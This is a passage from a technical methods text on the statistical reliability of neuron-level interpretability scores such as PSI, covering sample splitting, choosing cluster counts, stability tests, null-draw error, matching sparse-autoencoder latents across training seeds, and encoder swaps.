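which is 0 when the units don't differ. Suppose that the noise from 50 examples is exactly as large as the real spread between units. Two disjoint sets of 50 then correlate at 0.50, while nested sets of 40 and 50 correlate at 0.94. The second number would look excellent in a robustness appendix, although half the variance in the scores is noise.

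To obtain disjoint samples, the analyst randomly divides the images into two halves and finds the top n patches in each. Dividing images instead of patches keeps neighbouring crops of one photograph in the same half. If the dataset is too small for this, the analyst can split the 50 patches into two sets of 25 and correct the correlation r between them for the smaller sample size with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r). A correlation of 0.42 between the halves would imply about 0.59 for the full 50. The correction is exact only for averages, so it is only approximate for PSI.

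### Strongest examples or a wider range

Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that taking the strongest patches may miss polysemanticity at moderate activation. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) studied neurons in GPT-2 small and kept the first 100 examples that reached 75% of each neuron's maximum activation, instead of the top 100, to catch more varied behaviour. In one neuron, examples of the common behaviour outnumbered examples of a rare second behaviour by almost 50 to 1.

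At that ratio, a random sample of 50 examples has a 37% chance of containing no case of the rare behaviour,

$$\left(\frac{50}{51}\right)^{50}\approx 0.37,$$

and a 74% chance of containing fewer than two. With ten examples, the chance of missing it completely is 82%. It takes about 150 examples to bring that chance below 5%. No clustering algorithm can recover a group that isn't in the sample, so for units like this one n matters more than anything that happens afterwards.

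In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) sample examples from the whole range of activation. They study latents of transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. They sort a latent's activations into 20 bins and draw 100 examples, weighting each activation in a bin of size $n_b$ by $1/n_b^{0.9}$. A bin with 10,000 activations then has only about twice the total weight of a bin with ten. Without the weights, nearly all the examples would come from the low end, where most activations fall.

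Golimblevskaia and colleagues consider whole-range samples more representative of a latent's general behaviour. Their published comparison can't confirm this because it changes both the sampling rule and the text collection. The whole-range samples come from 24 million tokens of text, and the samples of strongest examples come from 2.3 billion. Descriptions from the larger collection scored best, but either change could be the reason.

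A low correlation between scores from two sampling rules also means something different from a low correlation between scores from two samples drawn by the same rule. A unit may respond at full strength only to dogs and at half strength to many furry things. A score from the top of the range and a score from the whole range would then both be correct, but they would measure different things. The analyst should therefore measure reliability within each rule, using disjoint samples, before comparing the rules.

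### Ways of setting the number of clusters

The number of clusters, k, is usually the clustering setting that matters most. SemanticLens fixes it at 2, as does *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) when searching for polysemantic neurons using each neuron's 100 strongest examples. PRISM fixes k at 5, and PSI chooses the value from 2 to 5 with the best silhouette score. NeuronScope uses HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm that groups points in crowded regions and leaves out isolated ones. *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues) criticises preset numbers and determines k automatically for each neuron. *DPMI* (Gupta and Kumar), a later index of polysemanticity, fits a Dirichlet-process mixture, a statistical model that infers the number of bell-shaped components from the data.

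These rules differ most on units whose activating examples don't form separate groups. Some of these units respond to one narrow concept, and others to a concept that varies gradually. For example, channel 1721 of ResNet-50 responds to dog faces in a range of poses.

| Rule for k | Unit with one concept | Unit with graded variation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | Two similar halves, so a nearly monosemantic score | A cut through the middle and an intermediate score |
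| Fixed at 5 | Five similar descriptions | Five slices, of which the outer ones may look unrelated |
| Best silhouette, 2 to 5 | Two to five arbitrary groups with a low silhouette | Usually two groups, sometimes with a high silhouette |
| Density-based | One cluster, several fragments or only outliers, depending on the thresholds | One long cluster if neighbouring examples are close enough |
| Dirichlet-process mixture | One component if the bell shape fits | One stretched component or several in a row |

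SPICE isn't in the table because the outcome for these units depends on whether its automatic rule can return a single cluster.

Fixing k at 2 can also produce misleading scores for units with three concepts. PURE's index for finding polysemantic neurons is the mean distance between examples in different clusters minus the mean distance between examples in the same cluster. The examples for neuron 1177 of ResNet-50 are far apart overall, but splitting them into two clusters barely reduces the distances within each cluster, apparently because the neuron has three meanings.

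Suppose every pair of concepts has a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is a straight-line distance of 1 for vectors of length one, and examples of the same concept coincide. A unit with two equally common concepts then gets an index of 1 − 0 = 1. With three concepts, one cluster has to hold two of them, so the mean distance within clusters rises to 0.4 and the index falls to 0.6, which makes the unit with more concepts appear less polysemantic. The SemanticLens score also falls, but only from 0.50 to 0.42.

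Some conclusions hold when k changes. Dreyer and colleagues also ran PURE's method for splitting neurons with k from 2 to 5, and it separated the examples better than an activation-based method at each value. They also found smaller distances within clusters at higher k, but this is weak evidence of cleaner concepts because dividing any set of points into more clusters reduces those distances.

When k is larger than the number of concepts, the same neuron can get different scores depending on how the algorithm splits the concepts into clusters. Suppose a language-model neuron has two concepts, and PRISM's descriptions have a similarity of 0.9 within a concept and 0.3 across concepts. If one concept gets two of the five clusters and the other gets three, four of the ten pairs of descriptions are within a concept, and the score is 0.54. If the split is one and four, six pairs are within a concept,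 and the score is 0.66.

PSI's rule handles graded variation poorly. If examples lie evenly along a line with no gaps, cutting the line into two equal pieces gives an average silhouette of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for three pieces and 0.56 for five. The rule therefore selects k = 2 and returns a silhouette that many analysts would read as clear structure. Real embeddings also vary in many other directions, which lowers the value, but a high silhouette still can't distinguish two concepts from a continuum, so PSI has to rely on its language component to do that. Gupta and Kumar report that channel 1721 had minor clusters by pose, and that a low D kept its PSI down.

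Density-based methods don't need k, but their thresholds indirectly determine the number of clusters. Liu and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to two, and they cluster sentences instead of activating examples. A language model produces these sentences by explaining the neuron and then splitting its explanation into single conditions. The mean number of clusters per neuron is between 4.5 and 5.5 in the tested layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but between 2.2 and 2.5 in those of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. With such a low minimum, two phrasings of one idea can form a cluster. One Llama neuron has six descriptions, two of which are about the start of a comment in program code. A larger minimum might shrink the difference between the models, so the counts need to be tested at several settings before anyone uses them to compare networks.

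The same caution applies to the results of Golimblevskaia and colleagues, who group inputs by the parts of the network that activated the latent, using DBSCAN, another density-based algorithm. Their averages range from 1.05 clusters per latent in layer 0 to 4.5 in layer 7, and they call for more analysis of the clustering settings to avoid splitting concepts into too many clusters. Foote instead merges examples step by step into a hierarchy and stops at a cosine distance of 0.5. This gave six clusters for one neuron, two of which concern numbers of events. A slightly looser threshold might merge those two, and the analyst can use the hierarchy to see at what distance that would happen.

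A Dirichlet-process mixture can return a single component, which is an advantage over PSI. But the number of clusters expected before seeing any data depends on its concentration parameter, α. With 50 examples, that number is about 4.5 for α = 1 and 1.4 for α = 0.1. On a toy benchmark, removing the Dirichlet-process mixture from DPMI lowered the correlation with the known answers by 0.040 to 0.045, a modest loss for a part that Gupta and Kumar call "essential". A stability test of DPMI should vary α, just as a test of PSI varies the range of k.

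### Resampling the partition

To test whether the clusters depend on the choice of examples, the analyst clusters several random subsamples and compares the results. The comparison uses only the examples that two subsamples share, on average 32 when each has 40 of the same 50 examples. Alternatively, the analyst can cluster two disjoint halves and assign each example to the nearest cluster centre from the other half. von Luxburg warns that very small subsamples may destroy the structure, while nearly identical ones give the same clusters whatever the data look like.

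Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the comparison has to ignore them. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) does this by counting pairs of examples. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of examples in cluster i of the first partition and cluster j of the second, with $a_i$ and $b_j$ the sizes of those clusters and N the number of shared examples. Then

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}-E}{\frac12\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right]-E},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{N}{2}}.$$

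E is the number of pairs expected to be together in both partitions by chance. The index is 1 for identical partitions and 0 on average for random ones.

Suppose both partitions divide 32 examples into 16 and 16, and two examples from each cluster have moved to the other. The first sum is 184, E is about 116, and the ARI is (184 − 116) / (240 − 116) = 0.55. The unadjusted Rand index, which is the share of pairs that both partitions put together or both keep apart, would be 0.77, but two random splits into halves would score about 0.50. A simpler measure is the share of examples that change cluster after the cluster numbers are matched as closely as possible, here 4 / 32 = 12.5%.

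The distribution of the ARI over many pairs of subsamples is more useful than its mean. Von Luxburg distinguishes jittering, in which the boundary between clusters shifts slightly, from jumping, in which the algorithm finds a different solution. Jittering gives ARI values that are all somewhat below 1, while jumping gives a mixture of high and low values. If the clustering jumps, the analyst shouldn't name the clusters. To keep random starts from affecting this test, each clustering should use many starts and keep the one with the smallest squared distances.

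If the score is stable but the clusters aren't, a ranking of units may still be usable, but a statement such as "this channel detects columns and foliage" isn't. If the clusters are stable but the score isn't, the instability comes from a later step, such as the prompts or the calibration.

### Stable partitions with the wrong k

Many analysts choose the k with the most stable partition, on the reasoning that a wrong k forces the algorithm to split or merge groups arbitrarily. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), showed that this reasoning fails for large samples. Their theorem concerns algorithms that minimise an objective, such as the mean squared distance to the nearest centre in k-means. It has three conditions:

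- The algorithm finds the best possible clustering of each sample.
- As the sample grows, the quality of that clustering on the full distribution approaches the best achievable.
- The full distribution has a unique best clustering.

Two clusterings from independent samples then become identical as the sample size goes to infinity. The theorem does not involve the correct number of clusters. Rakhlin and Caponnetto likewise prove in *Stability of K-Means Clustering* that k-means with a unique optimum is stable even if new data replace the entire sample.

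Ben-David and colleagues conjectured the converse, that several optima always produce instability, but proved it only for cases where a symmetry of the data maps every optimum to a different one. They expect stability at almost any k, given enough data, because real data are rarely perfectly symmetric.

One of their examples has points spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. The right number of clusters is 2, but the analyst sets k = 3. If both intervals hold half the points, splitting the first is exactly as good as splitting the second, and the result varies from sample to sample. Now move a little weight, so that the second interval holds 52%. An interval of length 4 has a variance of 1.33 around one centre and 0.33 around two. Splitting the second interval therefore costs

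$$0.48\times1.33+0.52\times0.33\approx0.81,$$

and splitting the first costs 0.85. With enough data, k-means always splits the second interval. The partition is perfectly stable, and k is wrong.

A score based on 50 examples may not meet the "enough data" condition. Going by the counts alone, the second interval would hold more than half of the points almost every time with 10,000 points, but only about 56% of the time with 50. The same wrong k would therefore look stable at n = 10,000 and unstable at n = 50. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) show that, without strong assumptions about the data, no general guarantee can bound the gap between stability at a finite sample size and its large-sample value.

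Stability is partly defensible as a guide to k. Ordinary k-means often stops at a solution that isn't the best one, so the first condition fails. If the groups are well separated and the starting centres are suitable, the algorithm then reaches the same solution each time with the right k, but different solutions when k is too large. Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009) use this in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* to explain why the most stable k is often the true one. Their proof of instability covers only two well-separated bell-shaped groups on a line, with k = 3. Von Luxburg concludes in her overview that the results may be either stable or unstable when k is too small.

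Graded variation is the harder case because it has no correct number of clusters above 1. Ben-David and colleagues note that an even spread along an interval has exactly one best k-means solution for every k, which is k equal pieces. With finite samples, the boundaries still move a little. For k = 2 and two independent samples of 50, the boundaries differ on average by about 5% of the interval, by an approximate calculation, which corresponds to an ARI of roughly 0.8. With samples of 5,000, the difference is about 0.5%. Many people would consider a partition with an ARI of 0.8 stable, even though these data contain no clusters.

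von Luxburg therefore describes comparing the stability with its value on data without clusters, for instance after shuffling each coordinate of the embeddings separately across examples. This also corrects for the fact that instability tends to rise with k even in structureless data. But she adds that in her experience the correction often made no difference, and that no thorough comparison of these procedures existed when she wrote.

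### Testing for a single cluster

Resampling with k = 2 or more clusters can't show that a unit has only one cluster, and a rule that always returns one cluster is trivially stable. Two common methods for choosing k include k = 1 among the candidates.

The gap statistic compares how tightly the data cluster with how tightly structureless reference data cluster. If $W_k$ is the sum of squared distances from the examples to their cluster centres, then

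$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=\mathrm{mean}\left(\log W_k^{\mathrm{ref}}\right)-\log W_k,$$

where the mean runs over many reference datasets. The analyst takes the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus the latter's standard error. If k = 1 already meets this condition, there is no evidence for several concepts.

The gap statistic's result depends heavily on the reference data. Embeddings of one concept may vary mostly along a single direction, such as pose. Splitting points spread evenly along a line into two clusters reduces $W_k$ to a quarter of its value, while splitting a cloud of 50 random points that fills all 512 dimensions of CLIP's space reduces it by only a few per cent. If the reference data were such a cloud, the single concept would appear to have two clusters. The reference data should therefore have the same spread as the examples along each of their principal components.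 Splitting the reference data then reduces $W_k$ about as much as splitting the evenly spread examples does, and the gap statistic correctly returns one cluster.

To compute prediction strength, the analyst splits the examples into two disjoint halves and groups each half into k clusters. The analyst then reassigns the second half's examples using the first half's cluster centres and calculates, for each of the second half's original clusters, the share of its pairs of examples that stay together. Prediction strength is the lowest of these shares. It is 1 for k = 1 by definition, and the usual rule is to choose the largest k for which it is at least 0.8 or 0.9.

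This works well when concepts form separate groups, but like other stability measures, it can also accept clusters when examples vary gradually. For examples spread evenly along a line, with k = 2 and 200 examples in each half, the calculation above gives a prediction strength of about 0.91, so the rule would accept at least two clusters. If the gap statistic returns one cluster and prediction strength returns two or more, graded variation is a likely reason, and the analyst should look at examples near the boundary before calling the unit polysemantic.

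## Repeating with different random seeds

Random seeds affect a neuron-level score in two ways. Measurement seeds control the randomness in computing the score: where the clustering starts, which examples or pairs the program samples, which null draws it makes, and which words a language model picks for a label. Changing a measurement seed leaves the unit the same, so any difference between two runs is noise in the score. Training seeds control the randomness in training the SAE or the network. A new training seed produces new units, so a difference in scores reflects both noise and real differences between the units.

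Gupta and Kumar say in their abstract that they check PSI with different random seeds, but they report no result from this check. It is therefore unclear how much of the weak agreement between PSI rankings at different values of n comes from randomness alone.

### Noise from measurement seeds

Many programs use a single seed for everything, so changing it changes the clustering, the sample and the null draws together. To separate these, the analyst gives each source its own random number generator and changes one seed while the others stay fixed. Let $s_i$ be the standard deviation of unit i's scores over R such runs. The typical noise from that source, over N units, is

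$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i^2}.$$

If the noise is roughly normal and similar for all units, the relative standard error of s is $1/\sqrt{2N(R-1)}$. Two runs on 200 units give a relative standard error of about 5%, while ten runs on a single unit give about 24%. A few runs are therefore enough to estimate how noisy a score usually is, but supporting a claim about one unit takes many more.

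The typical noise can also hide a few very unstable units. A new clustering start often changes nothing, but some units switch between two partitions. If 190 of 200 units never change and the other ten have a standard deviation of 0.15, s is only 0.03. The spread for each unit, or at least the 95th percentile across units, is therefore worth reporting.

The number of repeats depends on the precision needed. Averaging R runs divides the noise by √R, so reducing a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.01 takes 25 runs. For a ranking, the general Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

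$$\mathrm{ICC}_R=\frac{R\cdot\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(R-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}.$$

If a score has an ICC of 0.5 between single runs, averaging four runs raises it to 0.8 and averaging nine raises it to 0.9. Clustering starts don't need averaging if each clustering already keeps the best of many starts. For example, if one start finds the best partition 30% of the time, ten starts all miss it only about 3% of the time.

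Sampled examples can add a lot of noise to autointerpretation scores. One common version, the detection score, is the share of text passages for which a language model correctly predicts from a description whether the latent is active. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compute it from 14 passages per latent. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is

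$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{14}}\approx0.11.$$

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses 200 passages, which lowers the error to about 0.03. With 14 passages, a latent with a true accuracy of 95% still has a 49% chance of a perfect score, so a list of latents with perfect scores would change considerably with a new sample. Scores based on sampled pairs have the same problem, although there was little noise in the TMS check with 1,000 pairs per latent.

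Language models need a different test, because an analyst can make their output almost perfectly repeatable by always taking the most probable next word, and the same model would then repeat any mistake every time. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting with three models that judge which of two units has the more coherent images. It also presents each pair a second time with the positions swapped, which reveals whether the order affects the verdict. For a score like PRISM's, the equivalent is to shuffle the excerpts before asking for a description.

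Methods without an explicit random start are worth repeating too. DUNE, a method by Bağcı and colleagues, splits each neuron into subunits whose activations add up to the original neuron's activation. It groups inputs by which units in the previous layer contributed to that activation. When they ran it three times on identical data, the resulting subunits had an average similarity of 91.7% across runs.

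### The error from 20 null draws

PSI estimates the mean and the standard deviation of each null baseline from 20 random draws, and both estimates contain error. For M draws from a roughly normal baseline, the standard error of the resulting z-score is about

$$\mathrm{SE}(z)\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}+\frac{z^2}{2(M-1)}}.$$

The first term comes from the estimated mean and the second from the estimated standard deviation. At a true z of 2 and with 20 draws, the terms are 0.050 and 0.105, so the standard error is 0.39. The exact calibrated score would be 0.881, but a z one standard error lower or higher gives 0.833 or 0.916.

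| Null draws | Standard error of z | Calibrated score, one standard error either way |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.833 to 0.916 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.852 to 0.904 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.861 to 0.898 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.867 to 0.893 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.875 to 0.886 |

If all three components have a true z of 2 and independent errors, PSI is 0.68 with a standard error of about 0.06. The difference between two such channels has a standard error of about 0.08, so the null draws could easily produce a gap of 0.05 between them.

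The sigmoid makes errors at the top of the scale look smaller than they are. For a component with a true z of 5, the estimated z has a standard error of 0.84, but the calibrated score only moves between 0.985 and 0.997. These errors can still change the ranking, because the scores of all strong units fall in this narrow range. A component with a true z of 4 has roughly an 18% chance of scoring above one with a true z of 5 with 20 draws, and almost no chance with 1,000.

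More draws take little compute for Q and D, since shuffling labels or text embeddings doesn't require embedding new images. The calculation doesn't apply to S, because its rotated null draws could differ only through the clustering's starting point and rounding errors.

### Matching units between training runs

Latents in an SAE are numbered arbitrarily, so latent 17 in one run has no special connection to latent 17 in another. To find out whether a latent recurs, the analyst has to match latents between runs.

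Researchers usually compare latents from two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network by decoder similarity, the cosine similarity of the latents' decoder vectors. A latent's decoder vector is the direction it adds to the reconstructed activations. These vectors can be compared directly because both SAEs reconstruct activations in the same space.

Two networks trained from different seeds don't share a space, so their weights aren't directly comparable. Instead, the analyst can run the same inputs through both networks and correlate the units' activations. This takes a lot of data for rarely active units, because a unit that is active on one token in 100,000 is active only about ten times in a million tokens.

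The simplest way to match units between two runs is to pair each unit with its most similar counterpart. Suppose latent A of the first run has similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 with latents X and Y of the second, and latent B has 0.85 and 0.10. This rule pairs both A and B with X. Optimal assignment allows each latent only one partner and maximises the total similarity. It pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.65, because pairing A with X and B with Y gives 1.00. The Hungarian algorithm finds this solution efficiently even for thousands of latents.

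Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, average the similarities after optimal assignment. For two SAEs with n latents each and decoder vectors $a_i$ and $b_j$, their measure is

$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos(a_i,b_{\pi(i)})\right|,$$

where π runs over all one-to-one pairings. The absolute value also counts opposite directions as a match. This is questionable for SAEs, whose latents usually can't have negative activations, so that opposite decoder vectors have opposite effects.

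The alternative is to count the latents whose similarity exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions rarely come close to this. But it isn't a strict standard for sameness either: two vectors with a similarity of 0.7 share only about half their squared length. The threshold can also decide the result. Suppose that the first run finds three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and the second finds

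$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

The best similarity for every latent is 0.67. None of them recurs at a threshold of 0.7, and all of them recur at 0.65.

Real SAEs are less extreme because many latents have either a close counterpart or none at all. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several types of SAE. As it rose, fewer latents recurred in nearly every run, but the order of the SAE types stayed the same. Switching from their nearest-counterpart rule to optimal assignment barely changed the set of matched latents (Jaccard index 0.978), and Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same shared fraction with either rule. It is therefore more important to vary the threshold than the matching rule, and a plot of the shared fraction against the threshold is more informative than a single percentage.

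### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. The researchers counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

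They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent independently had a 42% chance of recurring in each run, only 1.3% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. So some latents recur reliably, while others hardly ever do.

Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this with 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one SAE, they computed the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The mean share was about 75%. About 52% of latents appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. A second table for the same layer and width gives 45% and 8%. These rates are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the matching rule ignores the encoder weights, though the network and the layer also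 differ.

An analyst can find the reliable latents with far fewer than 96 SAEs. A latent with a 50% chance of recurring in any one run has only a 3% chance of appearing in all of five further runs, while one with a 99% chance has a 95% chance of appearing in all five. Two SAEs are enough to estimate the overall shared fraction, but not to identify which latents recur regularly.

Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and reported a PW-MCC of 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which have a hard cap on the number of active latents. PW-MCC is an average similarity, not the share of latents that recur, so 0.80 could come from latents that all have a similarity of 0.80, or from 75% with a similarity of 0.97 and 25% with 0.30. The 0.80 is also a best case, because they chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC over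 the three runs.

Their breakdown by frequency is more useful for studying individual latents. The 127 rarest latents had a mean similarity of 0.51 to their counterparts, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. They also had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. High decoder similarity therefore usually corresponds to similar behaviour.

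Published results differ on which type of SAE is most reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for SAEs with a penalty on activity than for TopK SAEs. So did Gerasimov and colleagues, who classed under 1% of latents in penalty SAEs as unstable. Song and colleagues found the reverse, as did Bağcı and colleagues, who trained SAEs on DINOv2 from three sets of initial weights. In the DINOv2 study, mean similarity after optimal assignment was 81% for TopK SAEs and 13% for penalty SAEs.

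By an approximate calculation, optimally matching random vectors would give an average similarity of roughly 0.13 with 768 dimensions and 6,144 latents, about the same as the penalty-type SAE. But that SAE explained only 48% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK, so poor training may be the cause of its low similarity. The SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues were more evenly matched, explaining 83% for the penalty type and 89% for TopK with similar numbers of active latents. Song and colleagues also point to latents that almost never activate, which are more common in the penalty type and lower its average. A fair comparison of SAE types therefore has to keep reconstruction quality and sparsity roughly equal.

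Other training choices also affect stability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, raising the cap on active latents from 32 to 80 increased the unstable fraction from 5% to 12%. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap with more active latents. Longer training improved stability in both studies, but in GPT-2 the unstable fraction levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. Width had no consistent effect. Increasing it from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable fraction from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

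Most of these comparisons vary only the initial weights. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed sets both the initial weights and the sample of training data, and the paper describes its training runs as robust across two seeds. If the runs had disagreed, it would have been unclear whether the weights or the data were responsible. A full test varies the initial weights and the data separately, then together.

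### Stable scores from different latents

A neuron-level score can have the same distribution in every training run even if the units don't recur. Bağcı and colleagues' results show how much the stability of the scores can differ from the stability of the units. Their coherence score resembles MS, but uses only the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly and embeds them with the network under study. The table compares the mean coherence score, as a percentage, with the similarity of the latents between runs with different initial weights. The ± values are standard deviations over three samples of training data, so the two columns come from different repeats.

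| Method | Similarity across initial weights | Mean coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty-type SAE | 13.3% | 19.3 ± 0.3 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 50.8% | 52.1 ± 0.1 |
| Transcoder | 65.1% | 35.8 ± 2.1 |
| TopK SAE | 81.2% | 47.6 ± 0.3 |
| Archetypal SAE | 86.9% | 51.6 ± 0.5 |

The Matryoshka SAE's mean score varies least across seeds, but its latents are only 51% similar on average. The transcoder's latents are more similar, but its mean score varies about 16 times as much. DUNE's three runs started from the same network and repeated only the clustering, so its 91.7% isn't comparable with the other figures, although the paper ranks them together.

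Whether individual latents must recur across training runs depends on the claim. An analyst who says that one SAE design has more interpretable latents than another needs a difference in scores that holds across runs, but the same latents need not reappear. Recurrence is necessary to say that a network has a feature for legal citations because one latent responds to them. A high score doesn't show that a latent will recur. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for country abbreviations in United States Supreme Court citations that had a detection score of 0.865 but a similarity of only 0.10 to its counterpart in the second SAE.

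For latents that do recur, the analyst can compare the scores of the matched pairs. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, while two measurements of the same latent with different measurement seeds differ by 0.06. If the two sources are independent, real change accounts for

$$\sqrt{0.10^2-0.06^2}=0.08.$$

The shared fraction should appear next to this number, because matching leaves out the latents that changed most. Gerasimov and colleagues found that perfect detection scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones, so comparing only matched pairs overrepresents the SAE's more interpretable latents.

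The sample size for a claim about network training is the number of trained networks. PSI's comparison of layer3 and layer4 covers thousands of channels but only one trained ResNet-50. To show that the difference is typical of ResNet-50, an analyst would train several networks from different seeds and compute the difference in each. If positive and negative differences were equally likely, the probability that five networks would all show the same sign is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. For six networks, the probability is about 3%.

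### Several adequate decompositions

Latents can fail to recur even when training succeeds, because a network's activations may allow several equally good decompositions and each run may find a different one. In the three-dimensional example above, no latent recurs at a threshold of 0.7, yet both sets of latents span the same space. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an SAE's latents as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the network uses.

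Song and colleagues demonstrated the effect on artificial data with 80 known features. They trained TopK SAEs with 160 latents, twice as many as needed. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but only 0.77 to each other across runs. The runs differed because several latents can approximate the same feature, and each run uses the spare latents differently. The run-to-run figure alone therefore understates how well each SAE recovered the features.

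Song and colleagues nevertheless think that high consistency is achievable. They cite a theorem that two sparse decompositions must agree, apart from the order and scale of their vectors, if both reconstruct suitable data exactly and no two sparse combinations give the same result. For d latents, of which k are active, the theorem requires a particular set of

$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

data points. For their smallest artificial example, with d = 16 and k = 3, this is 940,800 points, and they trained on 50,000. The SAEs still reached a similarity of 0.97 to the true features, so the requirement is far from necessary. But it grows astronomically for real SAEs, which also don't reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem can't guarantee that they will agree.

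Gerasimov and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They built artificial data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 recurred in almost every SAE, while the 20 recurred about 25% of the time. The SAEs still recovered much of the plane. In GPT-2, unstable latents also occupy a smaller part of the space than stable ones, and the main directions of one SAE's unstable latents account for another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as for its own.

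This part of the space is still large, however, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, or 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random vector would have around 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size, so an overlap between runs is informative only if it is well above this level. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

Sparsity also limits how many decompositions are equally good. In the three-dimensional example, an input along one of the original axes needs one active latent in the first run but all three in the second. One of those three needs a negative activation, which most SAEs don't allow. An analyst who attributes low recurrence to the existence of several adequate decompositions should therefore check that the SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well with equally few active latents.

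Unstable latents, those that don't recur across seeds, may be less important. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the effect of removing stable latents from the reconstruction, then separately tested removing four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more. Many of the unstable latents responded to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. But when they built a new SAE from the most reproducible latents and trained it briefly, some of these latents became less reproducible. This suggests that directions specific to one run can still help to reconstruct the activations.

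## Changing the encoder

A neuron-level score can use an encoder to embed up to three things: the activating examples, a list of candidate names, and descriptions written by a language model. To interpret a report that a score is sensitive to the encoder, readers need to know which of these were embedded with a different encoder.

| Score | Encoder for examples | Encoder for candidate names | Encoder for descriptions |
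|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | CLIP's image encoder | CLIP's text encoder | – |
| MS | DINOv2 | – | – |
| SemanticLens | CLIP or another foundation model | – | – |
| PRISM | gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | – | The same |

To test a second encoder, the analyst can keep the clusters from the default run and use the second encoder only for the later steps. In PSI, a new text encoder then affects only D. Alternatively, the analyst can keep only the activating examples, which don't depend on the encoder, and repeat everything else with the second encoder. The clusters and the selected k can then change too, so the result shows how much the whole score depends on the encoder.

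PSI's component Q uses only class labels and cluster assignments, so it can't change while the clusters are fixed. If Q changes in a full rerun, the new encoder has grouped the patches differently.

With the clusters held fixed, the analyst can also check them by computing their silhouette with the new encoder's distances. The silhouette will usually fall a little, because k-means fitted the clusters to the first encoder. If it falls to about zero even though clustering with the new encoder gives well-separated clusters, the two encoders are grouping the patches by different properties, perhaps one by object and the other by colour. The ARI between the two partitions also measures this disagreement.

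### Why a CLIP text encoder can't be swapped alone

CLIP's training pulls the vectors of an image and its caption towards the same direction, but it doesn't determine which direction. Rotating all image and text vectors in the same way would leave every similarity unchanged. Two CLIP models trained separately can therefore use unrelated coordinates, even if both produce vectors of 512 numbers, so comparing one model's image vectors with the other's text vectors is meaningless.

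Such a mismatch wouldn't produce an error. Cosine similarities between unrelated directions in 512 dimensions average about zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.044. Among 1,602 independent normal values, the gap between the largest and the second largest averages about 0.28 standard deviations, so a mismatched text encoder could still give a D of about 0.01, which would look like an ordinary result.

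A valid test replaces the text encoder with one trained to match the same image encoder, such as a multilingual version that reproduces the original text vectors. Without such a replacement, the analyst has to change both of CLIP's encoders. Changing both alters the cluster prototypes as well as the prompt vectors, even if the assignment of patches to clusters stays fixed.

### PSI with a second text encoder

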